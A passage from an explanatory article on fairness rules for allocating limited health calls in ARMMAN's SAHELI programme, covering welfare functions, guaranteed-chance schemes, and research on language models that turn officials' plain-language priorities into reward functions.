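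Maximin can forgo very large gains to one group for tiny gains to another, as Killian and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose each unit of budget adds 100 points to a group that has 100, or 0.01 points to a group that has 0.01. With two units, a maximin planner would give both to the second group, raising it from 0.01 to 0.03 and forgoing a 200-point gain for the first.

All three rules are settings of one formula, the power mean, which Pardeshi, Foubert and Singh (2026), in *Online Social Welfare Function-based Resource Allocation*, use to score allocations:

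$$M = \left(\sum_i w_i\, v_i^{\,q}\right)^{1/q}$$

Here $v_i$ is person $i$'s outcome and the weights $w_i$ add up to 1. With equal weights, $q = 1$ ranks allocations in the same order as the sum. As $q$ approaches 0, the formula becomes Nash welfare, and as $q$ falls towards minus infinity, it becomes maximin. At $q = -1$, Esha would already get the only visit. The power mean responds to ratios between people's outcomes. The same paper covers two other families of functions, one that responds to absolute gaps and one that responds to rank order.

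### Dividing the budget between groups

Killian and colleagues' planner first divides the budget between the groups, then uses the Whittle ranking to choose people within each group.

The "water-filling" method for maximin gives one unit to the group with the lowest average outcome, recalculates, and repeats until the budget runs out. In the example, the groups start with average outcomes of 1 and 4. Group 1 gets the first unit and rises to 3, which is still below 4, so it gets the second unit too.

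For Nash welfare, the planner greedily gives each unit to the group whose outcome it would raise by the largest proportion. The first unit would triple group 1's outcome or double group 2's, so it goes to group 1. The second would raise group 1's outcome by two thirds but would still double group 2's, so it goes to group 2.

With a real restless bandit, nobody can calculate a large group's outcome exactly, so the planner uses an upper estimate. For 100 people, 20 interventions a round and 20 rounds, the proof behind this estimate allows an error of up to 1,600 points when the highest possible total is 2,000. The case for the method therefore depends on how well it does in simulations.

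Nash welfare also favours small groups. Suppose there are 22 calls for two groups, one of 10 women and one of 100, and each woman's outcome is 1 without a call and 2 with one. Every call adds one point, but a point is a much larger proportion of the small group's total. The planner would call all 10 women in the small group and only 12 of the other 100. Using group averages instead of totals would lead to the same allocation, because it divides the product for every possible allocation by the same number.

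Killian and colleagues correct for this by copying randomly chosen members of the smaller group until both groups are the same size. They divide the budget, then scale each group's share back to match the group's real size. In the example, the small group would get 2 calls and the large one 20, so a fifth of each group would get a call. The correction assumes that when a group and its budget grow by the same factor, its total outcome grows by that factor too. The researchers didn't prove this, but it held in their simulations.

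### What more equal results cost

They tested the rules on three simulated programmes, using the Gini index to measure inequality between the groups' average outcomes. The index is 0 when the averages are equal and rises towards 1 as they become more unequal.

The first programme had 100 invented people. With 20 interventions a round, maximin made the groups' outcomes about 20 times more equal than maximising the sum did, and the corrected Nash rule made them about 10 times more equal. The total hardly fell. With 33 interventions, maximin became wasteful because the planner kept giving interventions to two groups that barely responded, whereas under Nash welfare the extra help went to the three groups that did respond.

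In a simulated phone service with 200 mothers and 60 interventions a round, the two rules made outcomes two to four times more equal and reduced the total by at most 15%. That loss may be larger than it seems, because the total includes points people would have earned without help. If the total would have been 70 without interventions and 100 when maximizing the sum, a fall to 85 would eliminate half of the benefit.

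The third simulation, of a diabetes programme, included a measure of health. The planner could reward patients for staying in the programme, for healthy blood sugar, or for a mix of the two. When only blood sugar counted, maximin made outcomes about 1.5 times more equal across age and sex groups, and the total stayed almost the same.

### Guaranteeing a chance of help

Another approach is to share out the help itself, regardless of outcomes. Herlihy, Prins and colleagues (2021), in *Planning to Fairly Allocate*, point out that a planner directly controls who gets help but only indirectly affects their outcomes. People also differ so much in how readily they stick to a treatment that aiming for equal outcomes could greatly reduce the total benefit. Sharing out help also avoids turning patients away outright, which clinicians find distressing, and gives patients more reason to take part in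 a programme that might help them.

One planner gives everyone a minimum chance of help in every round. Within that limit, it picks the individual chances that maximise the time people spend in a good state, then draws names so that the number helped always matches the budget.

They simulated 100 people over 180 rounds, with 20 interventions in each round. The table shows how much of the Whittle ranking's benefit survived, where 0% would mean doing no better than giving no help:

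| Minimum chance per round | Share of interventions the minimum uses | Benefit kept | Benefit kept by reserving places |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6% | 28% | 88.7% | 90.8% |
| 10% | 50% | 80.8% | 81.5% |

Helping people in a fixed rotation kept only 57%.

The last column shows a simpler rule that Herlihy and colleagues used for comparison. It follows the Whittle ranking but reserves places, at random times, for people who haven't yet had a turn in the current 18 or 10 rounds. It kept slightly more of the benefit than the new planner and spread the help more evenly. One reason is probably that it takes account of how people are doing now, while the new planner gives a person the same chance in a good week as in a bad one.

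Li and Varakantham, whose simulation of people who never got help appeared earlier, also guarantee a number of turns. Their planner follows the Whittle ranking until someone is about to miss her minimum, then gives her the place of the lowest-ranked person selected. The cost was modest when people had to get their turns within 30 or 50 rounds, but large when they had to get them within 15. In the 15-round test, each of 100 people was supposed to get two turns. That takes 200 interventions and only 150 were available, so no planner could have met the rule as written. (Their formula for checking whether a rule is feasible seems to assume one turn each.)

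*Towards Soft Fairness in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Li and Varakantham, 2022) proposes a weaker rule, which requires only that nobody have a better chance of selection than someone whose selection would do more good in the long run. A plain lottery satisfies this rule, and so does always picking the people whose selection would do the most good, so the rule doesn't guarantee anyone a turn. A separate setting spreads the help by controlling how strongly the random draw favours those people.

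On data about patients who use breathing machines for sleep apnoea, this method kept 93% of the benefit. But choosing at random kept 79%, and planning one round ahead kept 98%. The patients were so alike that it didn't matter much who got help, so this is an easy test for a fairness rule.

### When a guaranteed call is wasted

A guaranteed call does little for a woman who would listen anyway or who doesn't respond to calls. The three women from the first section show how much this matters. If a woman has the same chance $c$ of a call every week, her weekly chance of coming back after a lapse is $a = (1-c)\,p_0 + c\,p_1$, and her chance of staying engaged is $b = (1-c)\,q_0 + c\,q_1$. By Herlihy and colleagues' formula, the share of weeks in which she is engaged settles at

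$$\frac{a}{1 - b + a}.$$

If a call has no effect on a woman who is already listening, this gives:

| | Never called | 10% chance of a call each week | Called every week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman A | 25% | 35% | 70% |
| Woman B | 63% | 64% | 72% |
| Woman C | 25% | 26% | 35% |

The 10% chance adds ten percentage points for A but only about one each for B and C, because B listens most weeks without any calls and C hardly responds to them.

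Sood, Jain and Gujar (2024), in *Fairness of Exposure in Online Restless Multi-armed Bandits*, would give people chances in proportion to their merit, which depends on the difference $\mu$ between the last column and the first (0.45 for A, 0.09 for B and 0.10 for C). In their main experiments, a person's merit is $e^{3\mu}$, so with one call a week, A would get it 59% of the time, B 20% and C 21%.

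The result depends heavily on the number 3. Raising it would concentrate the calls on A, and lowering it would bring the rule closer to a lottery. A woman whom calls don't help at all still has a merit of 1, which would give her about a quarter of A's chance.

Sood and colleagues prove that their software gets close to the right chances as it learns, provided it picks one person at a time. They don't measure how much benefit the rule gives up. The learning is also slow. In their smallest test, the guarantee applied only after 8 episodes of 200 rounds, which would be about 30 years of weekly decisions.

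Guaranteed calls look most wasteful when the planner has an exact model of how everyone would respond, as Herlihy and colleagues assume. SAHELI's planner had no such model. Its ranking was hardly better than a random order in two of the field tests, so assigning some of those calls by lottery would have sacrificed little benefit. The lottery would also have produced data on women the ranking never selected.

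But ARMMAN could have guaranteed each woman only a small chance of a call. The simulated planner could help one person in five each round, while the 2021 pilot could call only about one woman in 34 each week. Reserving half of the calls for this guarantee would have given each woman about a 1.5% chance of a call each week, or about 10% over the seven weeks.

### Sharing help while the software learns

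Many of these methods assume that the transition probabilities are known, but how a model learns them can shift help from one group to another, as it did in Wang and colleagues' comparison of training methods.

Verma, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Group Fairness in Predict-Then-Optimize Settings for Restless Bandits*, combined decision-focused learning with a method for dividing the budget between groups. They report that including fairness in the training made results much more equal with little loss in total gain, on synthetic and real datasets.

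Singh, Tambe and Taneja's *Towards Fairness Constrained Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* instead adds a penalty when the people the software selects differ from the population as a whole, and tests this on data from a maternal and child care programme. But a programme may not want to match the population. ARMMAN wanted SAHELI's calls to favour women with less schooling, and a penalty that covered education would have worked against that.

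Pardeshi and colleagues' software learns how much each person gains from help while it allocates that help under a chosen social welfare function. It starts with optimistic estimates so that it tries people it has little data on. In each round, it calculates the chance of help for each person that would give the best overall score, draws names using those chances, and updates its estimates from the results. The score uses each person's expected gain, which is her chance of help multiplied by her average gain when she gets it.

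The choice of function makes an enormous difference. Suppose there is one place a round for two people, one of whom gains 10 from it and the other 1:

| Rule | Chance for the person who gains 10 | Chance for the person who gains 1 | Expected gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 100% | 0% | 10 and 0 |
| Nash welfare | 50% | 50% | 5 and 0.5 |
| Maximin | 9% | 91% | 0.91 and 0.91 |

Under Nash welfare with equal weights, a lottery gives two people the same chance of getting a place however much each would gain, so the software doesn't need to learn their gains. Under maximin, the person who would gain less from the place gets it more often.

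These results depend on the assumption that people get nothing in rounds without help. That may be reasonable for tutoring slots, but it doesn't fit phone calls to mothers. Woman B would count as getting nothing in weeks without a call, although she listens in 63% of them. Pardeshi and colleagues think their method could extend to restless problems, but their experiments, which used 50 simulated people, didn't test any. They also warn that a person's gain may be hard to measure or open to dispute.

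### Simulated rules and deployed ones

SAHELI used the sum in regular operation. The tests of the alternatives described here were all simulations or analyses of existing data. Verily, a health technology company whose staff worked with Killian on the 2023 paper, calls that study a simulation exercise that needs real-world confirmation.

ARMMAN used only one rule to spread calls among the women, a maximum of one call each. Unlike a guaranteed minimum, this rule doesn't reserve calls for women who would gain little from them, but it also doesn't ensure that anyone gets a call.

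### Choosing the groups

Maximin and Nash welfare can only balance the groups that someone has defined, and that choice of groups may determine who gets help. Suppose one group has two women with outcomes of 8 and 2, and another has two women with outcomes of 4 each. The group averages are 5 and 4, so a maximin planner would help the second group, although the worst-off woman is in the first.

The planner also goes back to the ordinary Whittle ranking within each group, so woman C could still go without a call in any group that includes enough women like A. Sood and colleagues criticise group rules on similar grounds. Treating every woman as her own group would avoid the problem, but a programme would rarely have enough data on each woman to estimate her outcome. With groups of one, maximin would also direct calls to whoever was doing worst, even if calls had almost no effect on her.

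In Killian and colleagues' simulation of mothers, the groups matched how likely women were to respond to help. A real programme can only group women by what it has recorded. ARMMAN could have balanced calls by education, income or language, but not by caste or religion. Each group it could have used would contain women who respond well and women who don't, so the groups' averages could be equal while individual women's outcomes remained very unequal.

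### Equal listening and equal health

Even a perfectly fair division of listening may not be a fair division of health. Suppose the outcomes in the two-group example are weeks of listening, and a week does four times as much good in group 1, perhaps because its members have no other source of advice:

| Units to groups 1 and 2 | Weeks of listening | Health gained |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 2 | 1 and 12 | 4 and 12 |
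| 1 and 1 | 3 and 8 | 12 and 8 |
| 2 and 0 | 5 and 4 | 20 and 4 |

A maximin planner who counted weeks would choose the bottom row and leave group 2 with a health gain of 4, although the middle row would leave the worse-off group with 8. A planner who maximised total weeks would choose the top row, which has the smallest total health gain of the three.

Nash welfare does better here because it selects the middle row whether the planner counts weeks or health gained. Making every week worth four times as much in group 1 multiplies all three products by four, so their order stays the same. A planner could therefore get the right answer without knowing how much more a week of listening helps one group than the other.

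That advantage disappears if the groups would have different levels of health without the programme. Suppose group 2 would have 20 points of health anyway and group 1 would have none. The final levels of health for groups 1 and 2 would be 4 and 32, 12 and 28, or 20 and 24. The last pair has the largest product, so both units should go to group 1, but a planner who saw only the weeks of listening would still split them evenly. To avoid this, the planner would need to know how healthy each group would be without any messages, which couldn't be learned from SAHELI's phone records.

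## Who decides the objective, and can it be stated in plain language?

Someone has to pick a rule like those in the previous section, define the groups and set any weights. The researchers and ARMMAN's experts made the equivalent choices for SAHELI. Some of those researchers have since tried to let a programme's staff change the objective by typing an instruction in plain language.

### The people who set SAHELI's goals

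In their paper on the deployment, Verma and colleagues describe who took part in several of the decisions:

| Decision | Who made it |
|---|---|
| What counts as engaged | Researchers, with ARMMAN's subject experts |
| The six-week eligibility filter | Researchers, after discussions with ARMMAN |
| The twelve-week rest after a call | Researchers and ARMMAN's experts, using pilot results |
| The preference for women with lower incomes and less schooling | ARMMAN |

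They describe no similar discussion about giving every woman's listening the same weight, or about how steeply to discount later weeks.

During field visits, health workers told the researchers about network outages and repeat calls. This information led to the data cleaning and the longer rest period, but the reward stayed the same.

The formal study of health workers took place after SAHELI was already choosing whom they called. Its 24 interviews, held over six weeks, covered the workers' experiences and difficulties with the new system. Verma and colleagues report that conversations became more interactive because the workers knew they were supporting women who would otherwise be at high risk of dropping out. But the software ranked women by the expected effect of a call, so health workers who thought it ranked them by risk were badly placed to question the real objective.

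A year after a set of service calls, recipients were asked whether the call had helped them listen more regularly, which took that objective for granted. About half of the 134 who remembered the call (68) said it had, because it told them more about mMitra. But their answers couldn't show whether mothers would have preferred help with something else, and women who never got a call weren't included.

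The deployment paper does not describe mothers helping to choose the objective. They consented in a language of their choice, which let them refuse to take part but gave them no say in the programme's objective.

### From an instruction to a reward

ARMMAN's preference for poorer and less educated women never entered SAHELI's reward. Adding it would have meant rewriting the reward by hand, testing the result and repeating the work whenever priorities changed. Behari, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks*, tried to automate this with a language model, Google's Gemini Pro. Their method has four steps:

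1. An official types a priority, such as "slightly focus on the oldest by age distribution". The software adds a list of what the records contain, including age, language, schooling, income, phone ownership and preferred call time.
2. The language model writes two candidate rewards, each a single line of computer code.
3. For each candidate, the software works out whom to call and simulates the results. It then calculates each group's share of all the engaged weeks.
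4. The language model reads these shares and picks the candidate that fits the instruction better. The software puts the winner into the next request, and the language model tries to improve on it.

The official does nothing after the first step, though Behari and colleagues expect health experts to check the simulated shares before anyone uses a reward.

Researchers tested 16 instructions on simulated groups of 48 women, using records from a study of 7,668 mothers. For each instruction, a person also wrote a reward to serve as the right answer. A score of 1 means the language model's reward did as well as the human-written one, and 0 means it did no better than choosing women at random.

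| Reward | Average score |
|---|---|
| SAHELI's usual reward, which ignores the instruction | 0.57 |
| Language model, first attempt | 0.85 |
| Language model, after revising | 0.92 |

(The main text of the paper gives 0.87 and 0.93 for the last two, but the 16 individual scores average 0.85 and 0.92.)

Revising clearly helped with eight of the instructions. It also made a few results worse, and one perfect score fell to 0.92. The lowest final score, 0.74, was for favouring women with little education, one of the two preferences that ARMMAN actually had for SAHELI.

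The test was easier than it appears from these scores. The sample request that Behari and colleagues publish includes a worked example for women who are "older" and rich. Its reward gives 0.1 points for any engaged week and 2 more if the woman is in the favoured group, the same numbers used in the human-written answers. The example also identifies "older" as the 51–60 age band, which is the right answer to one of the 16 instructions.

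Gemini Pro was also an early model, and current ones would probably misread fewer instructions. But some instructions have no single correct reading. One was to give a slight preference to women with "technical challenges in reaching the phone". The human-written reward favored women who rely on a husband's or relative's phone. In one published attempt, the language model's reward also favored women who couldn't read and women who had asked for evening calls, which seems just as reasonable.

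### What "slightly" means

Even a simple instruction leaves a lot undecided. For "slightly focus on the oldest", the human-written reward gives 2.1 points for an engaged week from a woman in the oldest band and 0.1 for anyone else, so the older woman's week counts 21 times as much. Behari and colleagues publish four of the language model's rewards for the same instruction, and in these her week counts 1.2, 1.7, 2.3 and 21 times as much. They also differ on whether "oldest" starts at 31, 41 or 51.

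The size of the weight matters because it multiplies the Whittle index used to rank the women. If a woman's engaged weeks are worth three times as many points, her index triples. In the first section, woman A's index was ten times woman C's. If C is older and A is not, a weight of 2.3 still leaves A ahead, but a weight of 21 gives the call to C.

A weight on age can also move calls between groups that the instruction never mentions. Suppose a programme has 70 calls for 150 women who have stopped listening, and an official asks it to count older mothers three times as much:

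| Group | Women | Usual index | Calls | New index | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger, little schooling | 60 | 0.5 | 60 | 0.5 | 20 |
| Older, little schooling | 10 | 0.4 | 10 | 1.2 | 10 |
| Younger, more schooling | 40 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Older, more schooling | 40 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.6 | 40 |

Calls to women with little schooling fall from 70 to 30, because most of the older women in this example have more schooling. If the usual index roughly measures the engaged weeks a call adds, the total gain also falls, from 34 weeks to 22.

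A milder version of this appears in Behari and colleagues' results. In one run, the language model chose a reward that valued women over 40 at 21 times the rest instead of one that valued women over 30 at 2.3 times the rest. This raised the oldest band's share of engaged weeks from 28.2% to 31.7%. It also raised the share for women who had finished twelfth grade from 37.1% to 40.2%, and cut the share for those who had left school before passing tenth grade from 42.7% to 40.7%. An official following ARMMAN's priorities would not have wanted that shift toward more educated women. These changes are small and come from one simulated group. They measure listening, so the changes in calls could be larger or smaller.

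In the same results, women aged 51 to 60 account for almost a third of the engaged weeks in a programme for pregnant women and new mothers, while those aged 41 to 50 account for 3%. Hardly anyone gives birth in her fifties, so the ages in the records or the labels on the age bands are probably wrong. The language model favoured this group as instructed. It would help to show the table to a health worker, who would probably ask who these women were.

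### When instructions conflict

An official may want to favour two groups at once, such as older women and women with low incomes. Verma, Boehmer and colleagues (2024) found in *Balancing Act* that Behari and colleagues' method handled such requests unpredictably. It sometimes strongly favoured one group, and sometimes picked a reward even though another candidate was better for both.

In their alternative, the language model only writes 20 candidate rewards and no longer makes the final choice. A separate program scores each candidate on each part of the request, usually by simulation. It then combines the scores using a rule the official selects (the sum, Nash welfare or maximin), applied here to the parts of a request instead of to people. The official can also add requests to leave other groups' shares alone or to keep the total high.

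The main tests used 2,100 simulated mothers, with 210 calls a week for 12 weeks. The records contained too few service calls to estimate their effects, so the researchers invented the effects. The table shows average results for instructions that favoured one or two groups. The last column shows how far listening shifted between groups that the instruction didn't mention (0 means no shift).

| Who picks the reward, and from what request | Gain for favoured groups | Unintended shift |
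|---|---|---|
| Language model, priorities only | 6.8% | 0.30 |
| Language model, also asked to avoid shifts | −0.3% | 0.28 |
| Scoring program, priorities only | 13.1% | 0.32 |
| Scoring program, also asked to avoid shifts | 15.4% | 0.10 |

(For instructions with two favoured groups, the gain is the sum of both groups' gains.)

Asking the language model to avoid side effects hardly reduced them and eliminated the gain for the favoured groups. Measuring the side effects and counting them in the score cut them by about two thirds. The gain also rose from 13.1% to 15.4%, which is odd because adding a second goal shouldn't make the first easier to reach. The rise may be due to chance or noisy scores.

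Verma and colleagues show that if noise puts every score within about 10% of the truth, the chosen reward is at most 19% worse than the best candidate under the official's rule. That guarantee covers only the candidates that the language model wrote. The protection against side effects is also limited, because the program can only measure shifts between groups in the records. The tests covered age, income and education, but ARMMAN holds no data on caste or religion.

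### Training a smaller model

Simulating every candidate reward takes longer as the number of women grows, and a nonprofit may not want to send sensitive data to an outside company's model. In *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health*, Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) instead trained a small open model, Phi-3-mini, to write a good reward on the first attempt.

They started from a method called direct preference optimization (DPO). Training shows the model two rewards for the same instruction, along with a label for which one is better, and makes the model more likely to write the better one. The labels are unreliable here, because it's hard to tell from a line of code who will end up getting calls. Kim and colleagues therefore asked for each judgement ten times and used the share of votes, $q$, for the first reward. Their training then assumes that the true share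 could be as far away as

$$q \pm \sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)},$$

and uses whichever end of the range fits the model's current opinion worse. The number $\rho$ sets how cautious the training is. With $\rho = 0.1$, a vote of seven to three for a reward that the model already prefers counts as only about 56% support, while a unanimous vote keeps its full weight. The model therefore learns less from close votes.

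On 2,100 simulated mothers, the most cautious version scored 5,797 on human-written rewards, compared with 5,465 for ordinary DPO and 6,073 for Behari and colleagues' method with the larger Gemini 2.0. When the researchers flipped the preference labels 30% of the time, the cautious version still beat ordinary DPO, by 5,905 to 5,707. Both scored higher with the corrupted labels than with the originals, which suggests that the originals were already poor.

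The labels came from another language model, GPT-4o mini, because collecting them from people would have cost too much. All 9,500 comparisons, covering 190 instructions, therefore train the small model to match the larger model's choices. Nobody checked whether health workers would have made the same choices.

In one example, the instruction was to prefer "both young and elderly beneficiaries". The ordinary model also gave extra points for low education and low income, neither of which was in the instruction. The cautious model dropped the points for income but kept those for education.

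### Adding to the objective instead of replacing it

A reward written from scratch can also lose what the old one did well. *VORTEX* (Xiong and Tambe, 2025) keeps the programme's original reward and has a language model write only a bonus to add to it. After each simulated round, the language model compares the original objective and the official's priority with their levels in the previous round, then adjusts the bonus. In the paper's example, the original score falls from 82.4 to 80.7 while coverage of the favoured group rises from 22% to 27.5%. The language model then suggests a larger bonus for patients under 25 and a smaller one for those over 60.

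The bonus can change whom the software picks only if it depends on whether a person gets help or does well. In the published formula, it depends only on a woman's characteristics, so she would receive the same bonus with or without a call. Presumably the working version adds the bonus only when someone gets help.

Xiong and Tambe report that the method met officials' priorities better than earlier methods while keeping performance on the original objective high. They say it spares officials from setting a numerical weight between the two goals, but the language model now sets that weight through the size of the bonus. An official who sees both scores can at least judge whether 5.5 points of extra coverage is worth losing 1.7 points.

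### Do language models judge fairness as people do?

In several of these systems, a language model judges which allocation fits a person's wishes. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested how closely such judgements match people's. The study took 150 people's answers to ten questions each about dividing treasure among four pirates, then put the same questions to seven language models. Each question gave the value of ten items and the respondent's share. Some questions asked whether that share was acceptable, and others whether the respondent would rather swap with another pirate.

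The models gave the same answer as the matching person between 55% and 67% of the time, while a coin toss would match half the answers to a yes-or-no question. Larger models did no better. Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, came closest, while the much newer GPT-5.6 Terra agreed 61% of the time. Agreement was highest when a share was very large or very small, which is also when people agreed most with each other.

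The wording of the question had a large effect, and it didn't always work in the same direction for models as for people:

| | Called the share acceptable | Chose not to swap |
|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | 31% |
| Phi-4 | 63% | 26% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25% | 46% |

Most models were stricter than people. They usually accepted a share if no other pirate's looked better, but were much less willing than people to accept a reasonable compromise. Some people gave up value to help another pirate, but most models never did. Changing the pirates to siblings or refugees, or the treasure to disaster relief, barely changed the overall pattern.

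Han and colleagues then trained two of the models on the human answers. Phi-4 improved on some questions, mostly by learning to give the most common answer, but Gemma-3's accuracy on the swap questions fell by more than 40%.

This is only indirect evidence about phone calls to mothers. The models were judging their own share, not allocating help to others, and the questions didn't include need. Most of the people who answered were in the US and Canada. Still, the results are a reason not to substitute one model's judgment for the views of ARMMAN's staff, let alone those of mothers, especially when people disagree.

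### What an instruction can't supply

None of these papers reports using its method to allocate real help. Behari and colleagues state that ARMMAN had not deployed their method, and they tested it only in English. They intend it only for extra calls set aside for underrepresented groups, so that nobody loses a call she would otherwise have had. Verma and colleagues, in their 2026 summary of SAHELI, list steering by language model among the research that followed from the project, not as part of the system ARMMAN ran.

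The methods make an objective easier to change. They also make it easier to inspect, because a one-line reward and a table of who benefits are much clearer than a list of names. For example, if an official reads "21 times" but intended "twice", she can say so.

But an instruction can only use what the programme has recorded. Lalan and colleagues had no demographic information about the women in Kilkari, so they could not have acted on an instruction to favour older or poorer mothers. Behari and colleagues had some information about pregnancy history but left it out, so nobody could ask their system to favour women with a difficult previous pregnancy.

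Every reward in the tests still counts weeks of listening, weighted differently for different women. In principle, a weight could reflect how much a week of listening improves a woman's health. In the second section's example, an official could enter how much more good a week does for Chitra than for Asha, but the official would need health data to know that number.

Someone also needs the authority to give the instruction. If one manager wants to favour older mothers and another wants to favour poorer ones, the scoring program in *Balancing Act* can combine their requests, but a person still has to choose the rule for combining them and decide whose requests count. Plain language could let health workers and mothers propose priorities and see who would gain or lose before ARMMAN chose. The published tests didn't try this. Behari and colleagues checked their 16 instructions with ARMMAN but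 don't report any mothers taking part.
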